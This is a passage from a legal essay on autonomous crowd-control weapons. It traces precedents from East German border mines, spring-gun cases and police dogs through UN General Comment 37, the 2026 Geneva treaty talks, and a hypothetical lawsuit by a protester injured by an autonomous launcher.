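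On 5 October 1983 Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, announced that the country would dismantle the devices. Troops had removed them by the end of 1984 and the landmines by July 1985. Chronik der Mauer links the decision to a United Nations convention that restricts mines and other weapons with indiscriminate effects. Escapes did not surge, at least at first. West German border guards counted 13 people who reached Bavaria in 1983, down from 25 the year before, although East Germany had already removed the devices from some fences. These numbers are small, and East Germany was building new barriers further inland, but the figures cast doubt on whether it needed the devices even to prevent escapes.

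The death toll from the SM-70 alone is hard to establish. West German prosecutors counted 264 deaths at the border from all causes, and a campaign group counted 938. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) describes how fragmentation mines killed four people aged 20 to 28 between 1973 and 1984. One of them, Wolfgang Vogler, lay wounded for twenty minutes before guards dragged him to a lorry, and he reached a hospital two hours later. East German law required guards to give first aid to the wounded, but the SM-70 worked without a guard present, so there might be nobody to help.

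### The conviction of the leaders

After reunification, German prosecutors charged members of the National Defence Council, which set East Germany's border policy. In 1993 a Berlin court sentenced Heinz Kessler, a former defence minister, to seven and a half years and his deputy Fritz Streletz to five and a half. Their case covered seven deaths, five of them from mines. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the sentences but changed the convictions to intentional homicide committed as indirect principals, meaning people who commit a crime through others. Egon Krenz, East Germany's last Communist party leader, received six and a half years in 1997, but only for shootings by guards. He had joined the council in 1983 and argued that it had already decided by then to remove the automatic devices.

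The three men complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had punished them for acts that were legal when they committed them. East Germany's border law allowed the use of firearms to stop a serious crime, and its courts often treated an illegal crossing as one, since even using a ladder could count as "dangerous means". East Germany had never prosecuted anyone for these deaths, and the men said they could not have foreseen that a later state would prosecute them.

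The judges unanimously rejected the complaint, relying mainly on East Germany's own written law. Under the border law, firearms were the most extreme use of force, and guards had to preserve life where possible. The constitution protected every citizen's person and liberty. Despite these published rules, the leaders had issued secret orders to arrest or "annihilate" anyone who crossed, and the Court refused to treat that practice as law. The defence was even weaker for the devices, because the statute covered only firearms, while the use of mines was based on service regulations and orders.

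The Court held that using mines and automatic-fire systems flagrantly infringed East Germany's constitution "in view of their automatic and indiscriminate effect", and that the orders to guards did too. It also found that the deaths were not "absolutely necessary", the test from *McCann*, because the victims were unarmed and wanted only to leave.

The judges were deciding whether the convictions were retroactive, so their ruling is not a general ban on automatic weapons. The purpose of the force was unlawful whatever means the state used. Krenz's conviction shows this, because it stood even though no automatic device had killed anyone in his case. The judges did not explain what "automatic" added to "indiscriminate", and they did not need to, because a trip-wire device was both. The distinction matters now because software could be automatic but much less indiscriminate.

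In 1996, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court objected that the border orders left no room for proportionality. A guard could still disobey such an order or aim wide, but an SM-70, once armed, would fire whenever its wire was disturbed.

The leaders could be convicted even when no gunman had fired. The Federal Court of Justice reasoned that the border orders depended on the council's decisions, and that Kessler and Streletz knew troops would obey and people had died. The European Court of Human Rights added that they "knew – or should have known" that the practice violated human rights. This is a useful precedent against the excuse that nobody fired, but these men had approved a policy of stopping people even if that meant killing them. A police chief who buys a launcher that hits the wrong person usually has no such intent, so it would be much harder to convict him of homicide.

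### Warning signs and a long chain of command

Klaus Dieter Baumgarten commanded the border troops from 1979 and issued the yearly orders that turned the minister's instructions into detailed tasks. In 1996 a Berlin court sentenced him to six and a half years for homicide and attempted homicide. He took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee.

Excerpts from Baumgarten's orders in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Klaus Dieter Baumgarten v. Germany* (2003) show how much human work an automatic weapon requires. One order called for attention to the "functionality and full effectiveness" of the border installations, listed ten facilities with fragmentation mines, and set a minimum of 15 working days of maintenance a month. People repeatedly decided in writing that the devices should work, although nobody decided to shoot a particular fugitive.

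Baumgarten offered several defences that the owner of an automatic launcher might also use. He argued that the mines stood in closed military zones, behind high fences and clearly visible warning signs, so anyone who went in had chosen the danger. He also said that the mines were meant to stop a NATO attack, and that a commander so high in the chain of command could not control each use of force.

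The Committee found no violation in his conviction. It held that even as a last resort, lethal force may only be used to meet a "proportionate threat", and that using it disproportionately was already a crime under general principles of law. It did not address the argument about signs separately, but that argument fails under the same reasoning, because an unarmed person who ignores a warning sign does not become a threat to anyone else.

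In a later mine case, Turkey had laid mines on former grazing land near a village, and nine-year-old Erkan Erol and other children went in to gather their sheep. Harvard Law School's *Anti-Personnel Mines Case Decided by ECtHR* (2006) reports that the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held Turkey responsible because it had not taken the measures needed to keep civilians away. The duty of precaution therefore requires barriers and warnings even where a state has a military reason for its mines. East Germany had barriers and warnings at its border, but its leaders still went to prison because the mines served to stop people who had a right to leave.

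### The owner's limits apply to the trap

Landowners in England once set spring guns, loaded guns fired by a tripwire, against poachers and thieves. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), judges held that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood could not sue after stepping on a wire. Strong public protest led Parliament in 1827 to make it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to cause grievous injury, except inside a house at night.

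*Bird v Holbrook* (1828) concerned a shooting that happened before that statute. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20 from a walled garden, the owner set a spring gun there, with trip wires about fifteen inches above the ground, and put up no notice. Bird went in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun shot him. The judges found for Bird. Justice Burrough said that the owner could not even have taken Bird into custody, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

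American courts adopted the same principle. American law students usually read *Katko v. Briney* (1971), decided by the Supreme Court of Iowa. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to an iron bed, pointed it at the bedroom door and wired the trigger to the doorknob. Edward first aimed at stomach height, then lowered the gun to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko came in to steal old bottles and fruit jars, and the shot tore away much of his lower leg.

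The jury awarded Katko $30,000, a third of it in punitive damages, and the Iowa judges upheld the award although he was a thief. They relied on a rule in the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, that a landowner may not use a device to inflict death or serious harm that he could not lawfully inflict in person. The shotgun would have been justified only against an intruder who threatened life or serious injury, and Katko was stealing jars from an empty house. According to the *Restatement*, posting a warning does not entitle the owner to use such a device if he could not lawfully shoot the intruder himself after asking him to leave.

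In dissent, Justice Larson thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to hit anybody, since they said they wanted only to frighten intruders. The majority's answer follows from a line it quoted from the U.S. Supreme Court, which said that an owner who sets a trap expects a trespasser and prepares an injury "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it". A police force that programmed a launcher to fire pepperballs at trespassers would find it equally hard to argue that it had not meant to hit anyone.

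Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, uses the Iowa case to think about security robots. The rule applies easily to them because it depends on the owner's rights, not on the mechanism. It also leaves a large gap, because on this view a trap that happened to shoot a murderer would be lawful.

### Devices "without mercy or discretion"

California's judges closed that gap in criminal cases. Don Ceballos lived above his garage in San Anselmo. After someone stole tools and later tried to force the garage lock, he mounted a loaded pistol to fire when the door opened. Two days later, while Ceballos was out, an unarmed boy of 16 opened the door with a crowbar and was shot in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon. He appealed, arguing that he could lawfully have shot a burglar had he been at home.

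In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California upheld the conviction on two grounds. First, as under the Iowa rule, even a person in the garage could not lawfully have shot the boy, because the burglary put nobody's life in danger. Second, the court rejected the idea that a trap is legal whenever its victim turns out to be someone the owner could lawfully have shot. Under that idea, the owner's guilt would depend on luck, since he sets the gun before he knows who will come, whereas criminal law should tell people in advance how to behave.

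They also objected to the device itself. A person on the spot may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, but deadly mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion", and they endanger children, firefighters and police officers. The Iowa judges cited a Virginia case in which a spring gun killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop.

The Iowa rule allows a machine to do whatever its owner could lawfully do in person. But a deadly machine may be unlawful under the Californian rule even when a person would have been right to shoot, because a person might have noticed a reason to hold back.

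### Police dogs

American courts let police use force through a dog that chooses its own target. A police dog trained to "bite and hold" may search a building or woods out of its handler's sight. It bites the person it finds and holds on until the handler calls it off. The handler often does not know beforehand who that person will be.

Judges treat a police dog's bite as force used by its handler. They apply the reasonableness test from *Graham v. Connor* to the decision to release the dog and to the length of the bite. In *Miller v. Clark County* (2003), a dog held a fugitive's arm for up to a minute before a deputy reached them in dark woods. The Ninth Circuit counted the whole bite as the deputy's use of force and found it reasonable because the man was wanted for a felony and the deputies could not tell whether he was armed.

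The test still applies when police mistake someone's identity. In *Vathekan v. Prince George's County* (1998), police looking for a burglar sent a dog into a Maryland house, where it bit a woman who was asleep in bed. The Fourth Circuit treated this as a seizure because the handler had sent the dog in to find and bite whoever was there. It held that releasing the dog without a warning would be unreasonable, and left a jury to decide whether the handler had given one. By contrast, in *Dunigan v. Noble* (2004), the Sixth Circuit found no seizure when a leashed dog bit a bystander during an arrest and the handler had not intended the bite.

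A launcher that fires because it mistakes a raised phone for a bottle resembles the dog in the bedroom, because it did what its operators sent it to do, while one that fires because of a short circuit resembles the leashed dog.

The ruling most favourable to autonomous systems is *Lowry v. City of San Diego* (2017). Sara Lowry had gone back to her office after a night out, set off a burglar alarm and fallen asleep. Officers found a door open, shouted warnings and released a dog, which bit her lip. The Ninth Circuit held that using the dog was reasonable, although she was innocent and the dog could not tell. The decision shows that American law does not always require a person to look at the target before police use less-lethal force.

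But the reasons for that result are hard to reproduce with a launcher. The alarm gave officers grounds to suspect a burglar in that particular building. They gave a warning first, and the handler followed the dog in and called it off almost at once. The Brineys set their shotgun five weeks before it shot a burglar, when nobody yet suspected him. A launcher that police switch on before a march is closer to the shotgun in this respect, even if its software can distinguish targets much better than a dog can.

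In *Campbell v. City of Springboro* (2012), the Sixth Circuit let a claim proceed against an Ohio handler whose dog had bitten two people after its training had lapsed. Police who skipped the tests on an autonomous system's software update would face a similar argument.

### When a camera replaces the wire

The rule that a device may do no more than its owner could do in person is the firmest of these principles, because it does not depend on how well the device's sensors work. If an officer in the city square could not lawfully gas a stone-thrower who was walking away, the launcher may not either. Police may do more than a landowner, since they may disperse crowds and make arrests. But the result depends on what the imagined officer would know. Police lawyers would say the officer knows only what the camera detected. The Californian judges had in mind a person who would "realize the true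 state of affairs", and who could therefore ask the students in the Davis breezeway why they had not left.

The charge of indiscriminate effect applies much less to weapons controlled by software than to guns fired by a trip wire. A trip wire reacts in the same way to a fugitive, a lost child and a border guard. Software can ignore people in uniform or people below a certain height, and it can require a throwing motion before it fires. It still makes errors, as the software in the French trial did, but better software and stricter thresholds can reduce them. Tear gas remains indiscriminate however good the software is.

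The California court's worry about luck also applies less to the launcher. Ceballos had no idea who would open his garage, but an operator with honest test results would know roughly how often the launcher picks the wrong person, and a legislature could limit that rate. Knowing the average would still do little for a person wrongly picked, and the operator would still be switching on the weapon before knowing who would be there.

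The objection about discretion still partly holds. Designers can program a launcher to hold fire when somebody raises their hands, turns away or is carrying a child, and it will follow those instructions more reliably than a frightened officer. But the instructions cover only the situations the designers anticipated, and protests produce others, such as a man climbing a barrier because someone behind him has collapsed. Newer software might interpret that scene correctly, but it would then be making the judgment itself, and no spring-gun case had to decide whether the law should accept a machine's judgment in place of a person's.

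A person at the trigger is a safeguard only if the orders, and the consequences of disobeying them, leave that person free not to fire. The orders to East German guards stayed the same after East Germany removed the SM-70s. In November 1986 two guards shot Michael Bittner in the back as he climbed the Berlin Wall on a ladder, and they received medals and extra leave for it.

The analogy is weakest for weapons that do only minor harm. The spring-gun judges were concerned with death and serious injury, and they gave the protection of human life as the reason for the rule. Owners may protect land with barbed wire, and none of these rulings forbids a device that does minor harm. The rulings might not cover a launcher that sprayed a mild irritant in the open air, but they would cover one that fired pepperballs at head height.

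Iowa has since made it a crime to set a spring gun or trap "in any place" if a person is meant to spring it and it can seriously injure them. The section, the Iowa Legislature's *Spring guns and traps* (2017), dates from the late 1970s. It has no exception for dangerous intruders or for the police, though the police might rely on other laws that justify force. If a camera-triggered launcher fired pepperballs at a protester who raised an arm, a court applying the section would have to decide whether the protester had sprung a trap.

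## The United Nations rule against autonomous weapons at assemblies

The main international rule on autonomous weapons at protests is in paragraph 95 of the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 37 (2020), which interprets the right of peaceful assembly. The rule has a limit similar to that of the spring-gun cases, in which judges condemned devices that could kill or maim but did not settle how the law should treat a device that only stings. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but those talks concern war.

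### What paragraph 95 requires

Under paragraph 95, fully autonomous weapons "shall never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". The Committee describes these as systems "where lethal force can be used against assembly participants", with no meaningful human intervention after deployment. It does not ban remotely controlled weapons, but it warns that they may escalate tensions and says police should use them "only with great caution". A state is "fully responsible" for any remotely controlled weapons it uses at an assembly.

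The gas drones over Gaza, Shambhu and Tirana and the launchers in Hebron and al-Aroub all seem to have had human operators, so paragraph 95 calls for "great caution" in using them but does not forbid them. That standard gives a court little to enforce. Other paragraphs are more specific, such as the rule that uniformed officers at an assembly should always display identification, but people in a crowd cannot see the identification of a drone pilot several streets away.

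The Committee's authority comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty it supervises, which binds the states that have joined it, including the United States, India, Israel, Albania and France. The Committee's members are independent experts. States do not vote on its general comments, and the comments are not binding in themselves. In the *Diallo* case (2010), the International Court of Justice said that it gave the Committee's interpretations "great weight" but did not have to follow them. A government that deployed an armed autonomous system over a march would therefore have to explain why its reading of the treaty was better than the Committee's.

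How much the rule helps an injured protester depends on the country. The United States has long maintained that general comments do not bind it, and it ratified the Covenant on terms that generally prevent people from suing under it in American courts. People can complain to the Committee only if their state has accepted a separate protocol. Albania and France have accepted it, but India, Israel and the United States have not. Someone hurt in Tirana could therefore complain in principle, as the East German general Klaus Dieter Baumgarten did against Germany, but someone hurt at Shambhu, in India, could not.

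### How the Committee chose the words

Christof Heyns, who had compared national laws on police force for the UN, later joined the Human Rights Committee and led the drafting of General Comment 37. The Committee discussed the passage on machines on 7 November 2019, and its *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019) shows how the wording changed.

Heyns had just added "meaningful" before "human intervention". Without that word, a police force could have argued that an operator who tapped "approve" forty times a minute was intervening. Another member, Gentian Zyberi, understood that fully autonomous weapons were in development but was unsure which existing systems belonged in the category. According to the record, nobody gave him an example. His doubt was reasonable, and it is still reasonable for crowd-control systems.

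The draft rule was that autonomous weapons "should never be used" at assemblies. Vasilka Sancin proposed "shall", and Heyns agreed. The change turned a recommendation into a statement of what the treaty requires. Human Rights Watch quotes the published version as "must never", which is equally firm. The sentence on remotely controlled weapons kept the weaker "should".

The members also reworded the sentence on state responsibility. The draft made the state responsible for "any remotely controlled use of force". Andreas Zimmermann asked whether this meant force by the state or by third parties. Sancin thought the sentence should refer to weapons systems rather than force. Another member suggested "gadgets", which Heyns rejected because police might use a gadget only to observe. He offered versions that mentioned the state's "agents", but the final text makes the state responsible for any remotely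 controlled weapons systems "it uses". This wording helps victims because, if a remote launcher misfires, the police cannot escape responsibility by arguing that no officer used force at that moment.

Heyns told the members that the draft did not bar drones, which might be tolerable in a hostage situation. He said there was strong opposition, however, to dropping tear gas on assemblies from helicopters. He also asked who should be responsible for a robot's mistaken decision. He thought the Committee was not well placed to give detailed guidance on such questions but should draw attention to them.

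### Whether the ban covers tear gas and pepper balls

In November 2019 the draft ban covered "lethal or less-lethal force", but by July 2020 the Committee had removed "or less-lethal". The deletion is strong evidence that the ban covers only systems that can use lethal force. A government may have objected when the Committee invited comments, or the members may have wanted to match their earlier interpretation of the right to life, but both explanations are guesses.

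A lawyer for protesters could still rely on the words "can be used", which concern what a system is able to do. If the launcher over the city square accepts rubber-coated metal bullets as well as gas, it can arguably use lethal force even when loaded only with gas, since the Committee applies the same threshold to those bullets as to firearms. This is a decent argument, but police could avoid it by buying a launcher that takes only gas or pepper balls. A much weaker argument is that every less-lethal weapon is covered because it sometimes kills, as gas canisters did at the Gaza fence. Almost any weapon can kill, so the word "lethal" would then exclude almost nothing.

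General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the right to life, applies more widely than the rule on assemblies but is less strict. In it, the Committee said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" (quoted in Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights*, 2025), in war or peace, unless their use has been established to conform with the right to life. This applies at a border fence or in a besieged building as well as at a protest. However, a state can meet the condition, and it does not cover a machine that never endangers life.

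The Committee's general rules on less-lethal weapons apply whether or not a machine fires them. The rules require that the weapons undergo strict independent testing and that the officers who deploy them be trained. For testing, the Committee cites the UN's guidance on these weapons. In 2024, the UN's expert on freedom of assembly presented a model protocol on policing protests, but it is advice to police forces and could not by itself extend the ban.

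Several of these rules would be hard for an autonomous gas launcher in the square to satisfy:

- **The order.** Only an authorised official may order the dispersal of a peaceful assembly. A launcher could help carry out that order but could not give it.
- **The warning.** The launcher would have to hold its gas until people had heard a spoken warning and had time to leave.
- **The rule for firing.** National law may not "make under-protective generalisations", and the Committee's example is a simple instruction to "shoot for the legs". A setting that fires at any throwing arm is a generalisation of the same kind.
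- **The report.** Those who use force must answer for each use, and where it injures someone their report must give the reasons. A log could show that an arm crossed a threshold at 5.14 p.m., but somebody would still have to explain why force was necessary.

Together, these rules come close to forbidding a launcher that fires gas into a crowd without a human decision. They less clearly forbid a launcher that fires pepper balls only at people it identifies as throwing objects, after an official has ordered the crowd to leave. Its owners would argue that they had set a narrow rule for when it fires, tested that rule and taken responsibility for every shot.

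The ban on lethal systems probably still applies when a crowd is violent. Paragraph 95 refers to "an assembly" without specifying a peaceful one, and the Committee's rules on force also cover violent participants.

### Why forbid the machines

In 2016, before Heyns joined the Committee, he and Maina Kiai, then the UN's expert on freedom of assembly, proposed a broader rule than the one the Committee adopted. In a joint report quoted by Human Rights Watch, they called for a ban on autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control, and did not limit the ban to lethal weapons. They wrote that police officers must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

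One reason was Heyns's concern that force becomes depersonalised when software decides to harm someone, because no human has considered that person and concluded that the harm was justified. Human Rights Watch makes a similar argument from dignity, that an algorithm reduces its target to data points and a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes.

Heyns's concern that machines use force without considering the individual also applies to tear gas. An officer who fires a canister into a crowd has not considered the woman selling drinks at the back, yet the Committee allows tear gas as a last resort. A machine that picks out one stone-thrower at least responds to something that person did. The concern is stronger for killing, where a mistake is permanent and the person on the spot is the last one who could decide to spare a life. That may be a good reason to limit the absolute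 ban to lethal force, though it may not have been the Committee's reason.

The Geneva Academy, a research centre on humanitarian law and human rights, bases a similar objection on what it calls a duty to "individuate" force. Outside combat, a state has to justify each use of force against the particular person it affects, and on this view criteria written in advance cannot do that. Defenders of autonomous systems would say that the software does assess individuals, because it checks each person against the criteria, perhaps more consistently than a tired officer would. This is a fair answer if the criteria include everything relevant, but they may not cover someone whose reason for acting nobody anticipated, like the man climbing the barrier in the previous section.

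Human Rights Watch applies these objections to protests. Peaceful people may carry mock weapons or wear hoods, and violent counter-protesters may attack a peaceful group. An officer may need to know the history of the dispute and how the participants behave to tell who started a fight and who is defending himself. Human Rights Watch argues that nobody could program or train a machine to assess every variable in such a fast-changing setting. It adds that people may not know how to behave in front of a machine, and that the machine may mistake their fear for a threat.

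Part of this argument would also count against human officers, who cannot assess every variable either, as the Davis breezeway case showed. Its predictions about technology are the part most likely to become outdated. Newer software can interpret a scene far better than the products in the French trial, but when violence is rare, its errors would still fall mostly on peaceful people.

The point about negotiation is stronger. Police often calm a protest by talking to it, and Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could mediate. Software can now converse fluently through a loudspeaker, but a negotiator must also be able to keep promises. A commander can offer to pull the line back twenty metres if the stone-throwing stops, and then do it. An autonomous launcher could do so only if police had given it authority over their own officers, which nobody proposes.

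Finally, autonomous weapons could deter people from protesting at all. Peter Asaro, the philosopher who wrote about the "deadly design problem", argues that the mere threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power, much as fear of the police and army does now. Governments already frighten protesters without autonomous weapons, so this argument depends on how much fear the machines add. They could add a good deal under a government whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd, because a machine would carry out the order, but they would add less under a government that expects its officers to obey anyway.

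### Whether precise machines would do less harm

The strongest argument against extending the ban to less-lethal machines is that they could injure fewer people than officers do. Suppose 400 people are in a city square and six of them are throwing stones. If police clear the square with gas, the 394 peaceful people breathe it too. If police instead use a pepper-ball launcher whose software selects 95 per cent of throwers and wrongly selects 1 per cent of everyone else, it would hit about six throwers and four peaceful people.

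The launcher compares less favorably the longer it runs, because false alarms accumulate. If it reassessed everyone each minute for an hour, it could hit up to about 180 peaceful people. Most people recover from gas in the open air within hours, while a pepper ball in the eye can blind. A fair comparison would need figures for the severity of injuries as well as their number, and no police force has tested such a launcher on a crowd.

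Both calculations also assume that police had to act. If six people are throwing stones that fall short of the police line, the lawful choice may be to arrest them later or to wait. A machine is better than gas only where gas would have been lawful.

The benefits of precision come mainly from aiming, and a computer-aimed launcher provides them while a person still decides whether to fire. Making the launcher autonomous adds speed and saves staff. Speed could matter against someone about to throw a petrol bomb at close range, but much less against stones. This argument seems the best answer to the case for autonomous less-lethal machines, but it works only if the operator has time to look. The turret at al-Aroub had an operator, and residents said it still fired gas often.

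### Where the treaty talks stood in November 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026 under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch.

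The experts agreed on their report on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling. Austria said that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that were by then willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress the group had made.

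All the member states then met for a five-day conference in November. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened the proposal. They first replaced "protocol" with an instrument containing both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

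The experts now have until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting is finished, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The critics have the stronger argument, because a state that rejected the word "negotiate" in 2026 can use the same veto to block a binding text in 2028.

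### The governments that oppose new rules

In September, Russia objected that existing law, including the law of war, already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and said it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that humans should control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how. It also argued that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Jurist reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.

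Türkiye joined the September consensus but said that the work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. According to the United Nations transcript of the experts' final day, its delegate said that references to human judgment and control created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control of a weapon. Türkiye also did not want the report to oblige states to share source code or training data. Access to this material would matter to protesters because a court would need it to find out why a machine had chosen its target.

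China and Britain took positions in between. Both welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate that all members could accept, but neither called for a treaty in its September statements.

The argument that existing law is sufficient has some weight in war, where rules on distinction and proportionality govern every weapon. It is harder to make for policing, because the existing law there includes the Covenant, which the Human Rights Committee interprets as forbidding lethal autonomous systems at assemblies. A government that relied on existing law would have to accept this interpretation or explain why it disagrees.

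### Whether any draft reaches policing

The convention's rules do not cover most protests. When member states amended its first article in 2001 to extend it to civil wars, they excluded "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". A later protocol may set a different scope, but the drafts do not do so.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December, deals with armed conflict. It forbids making civilians "the object of an attack" and lists the wartime duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. It does not mention the police, assemblies or human rights law. One clause would require human judgment and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular" the law of war. That wording could have covered human rights law, but when Robert in den Bosch presented the final elements in September, he described the requirement more narrowly,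 as concerning international law "applicable in armed conflict".

The draft's title refers to "lethal" weapons, but its definition is broader. It covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if an operator set the target parameters beforehand. A system is not exempt because it can be used to injure people or damage objects without killing anyone. In den Bosch explained in September that the test is what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for. A launcher firing pepper balls could plausibly meet this definition.

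Less-lethal machines used at ordinary protests therefore probably fall under neither set of rules. General Comment 37 covers protests but probably not these machines, and the Geneva draft, which may cover the machines, does not apply to ordinary protests.

| Text | Status | Applies to police at a protest? | Covers less-lethal machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Comment 37, paragraph 95 | Interpretation of a binding treaty | Yes | Probably not |
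| General Comment 36 | Interpretation of a binding treaty | Yes | Only if they endanger life |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Draft, legal force undecided | No | Probably |
| Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty | Campaign proposal | Yes | Yes |

Human Rights Watch designed its proposed treaty to avoid this gap. The treaty would apply to peacetime policing as well as war, and would impose a general duty to keep meaningful human control over "the use of force", a phrase that covers both. It would also ban all autonomous systems that target people. The ICRC (2026) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people too, but has proposed it in talks on armed conflict.

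Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Human Rights Watch favours a forum that takes decisions by vote. Negotiators there could include policing in the treaty from the start, without the convention's exclusion of riots. Russia, the United States and other opponents could refuse to join, however, and would then not be bound by it. The treaty could still change what police forces in its member states may buy.

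## Who answers when a machine injures a protester

A protester injured by a machine needs someone who can be sued, prosecuted or at least questioned. Some philosophers and campaigners argue that an autonomous system would leave her with nobody to hold responsible. They developed this argument, called the responsibility gap, for learning machines and for war. The law on police injuries differs from the law of war in ways that mostly help her, although American law contains obstacles that predate autonomous systems.

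### Four claims inside the responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that it is fair to hold people responsible for a result only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With ordinary machines, the operating manual shows who had control. It describes what the machine will do, and an operator who then switches it on takes over responsibility from the maker. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

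Matthias thinks machines that keep learning after the sale upset this arrangement, because their behaviour changes from what the manual describes. He imagines a robot pet that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. The makers did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so its errors are part of how it works, not a flaw in one unit.

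In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines a wartime case in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that neither the programmers, the commanding officer, nor the aircraft can fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict what a learning system will do. The commanding officer did not control the choice. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that would move us to pity, an objection that Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls "no appropriate subject of punishment." Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who can act on their own but cannot bear the blame. He argues that somebody must be answerable for every death in a just war, so armies should not use these weapons.

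Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) put the argument in legal terms. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which a machine lacks. Commanders are responsible for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but this rule does not apply if the machine cannot commit a crime. In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch extended this reasoning to police superiors. It added that nobody may be able to reconstruct how a deep-learning system selected its target.

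These arguments combine four separate claims: nobody intended the injury, nobody could have foreseen it, nobody can explain it, and nobody can punish the machine. Each matters in a different legal proceeding. Lack of intent usually defeats a charge of deliberate wounding, but it is no defence to a negligence suit.

### A raised phone

Suppose police in a California city mount an autonomous launcher above the main square and load it with pepper balls. Its software scores how closely each person's movements resemble a throw, from 0 to 100, and the launcher fires at anyone who scores above a threshold. The maker sets the threshold at 97. In the city's trials, too many throwers score below that, so a captain lowers it to 90 and the police chief signs a form approving the change. The test report attached to the form estimates that the launcher will now wrongly fire at about one in a thousand peaceful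 people per hour of use, ten times as many as before.

Some weeks later, 5,000 people attend a rally and a few of them throw bottles. A sergeant plays a recorded order to leave, waits ten minutes and switches the launcher on. Ana, a student standing forty metres from the nearest bottle-thrower, lifts her phone over her head to film. The software scores the movement at 93. A pepper ball hits her in the left eye, permanently blinding it. The sergeant hears about it from a medic four minutes later.

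Nobody wanted to hurt Ana or knew of her before the shot. But the launcher would not have fired if the captain had left the threshold unchanged, the chief had refused to sign, or the sergeant had kept it switched off.

### Suing the police

Ana's main legal option is Section 1983, an 1871 federal statute that lets people claim damages from anyone who violates their constitutional rights while using state or local authority. She would have to show that the police seized her and that the force was unreasonable. Under *Brower* and *Graham* she has a good case on both.

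The injured protester also needs a defendant, and each official is liable only for his or her own conduct. Her lawyers would cite the police dog rulings, where courts treat a bite as force used by the handler who released the dog. On that view, the sergeant used force by switching on the launcher.

The sergeant would then claim qualified immunity. This Supreme Court rule protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time, which usually means a court had already ruled similar conduct unlawful. Ana would cite the Davis breezeway case, in which the Ninth Circuit refused immunity to the officers. The sergeant would reply that those officers chose to shoot at a group of students, and that no court had ruled it unlawful to switch on a launcher the department had tested and approved.

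The sergeant would probably win. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), judges have been free to grant immunity without deciding whether the force was lawful. If they did so here, the next person injured by a launcher would still have no ruling to cite.

The sergeant's position would be much weaker if the launcher had already hit somebody holding a phone that evening and the sergeant had left it running. Human Rights Watch warns of an "accountability-free period", in which a machine can go on causing harm until somebody has notice of the fault. It asks whether one robot's error gives notice about others with the same programming. One error should give notice, because copies of the same software version share the same weaknesses. A report from another city could therefore end the period for every police force that received it.

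The city is a better defendant than the police sergeant, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is not liable just because it employs someone who violated a person's rights. The plaintiff must show that the city's own policy or custom was the "moving force" behind the violation. This is often the hardest part of a case about officers, because few cities have written policies that allow them to shoot peaceful people.

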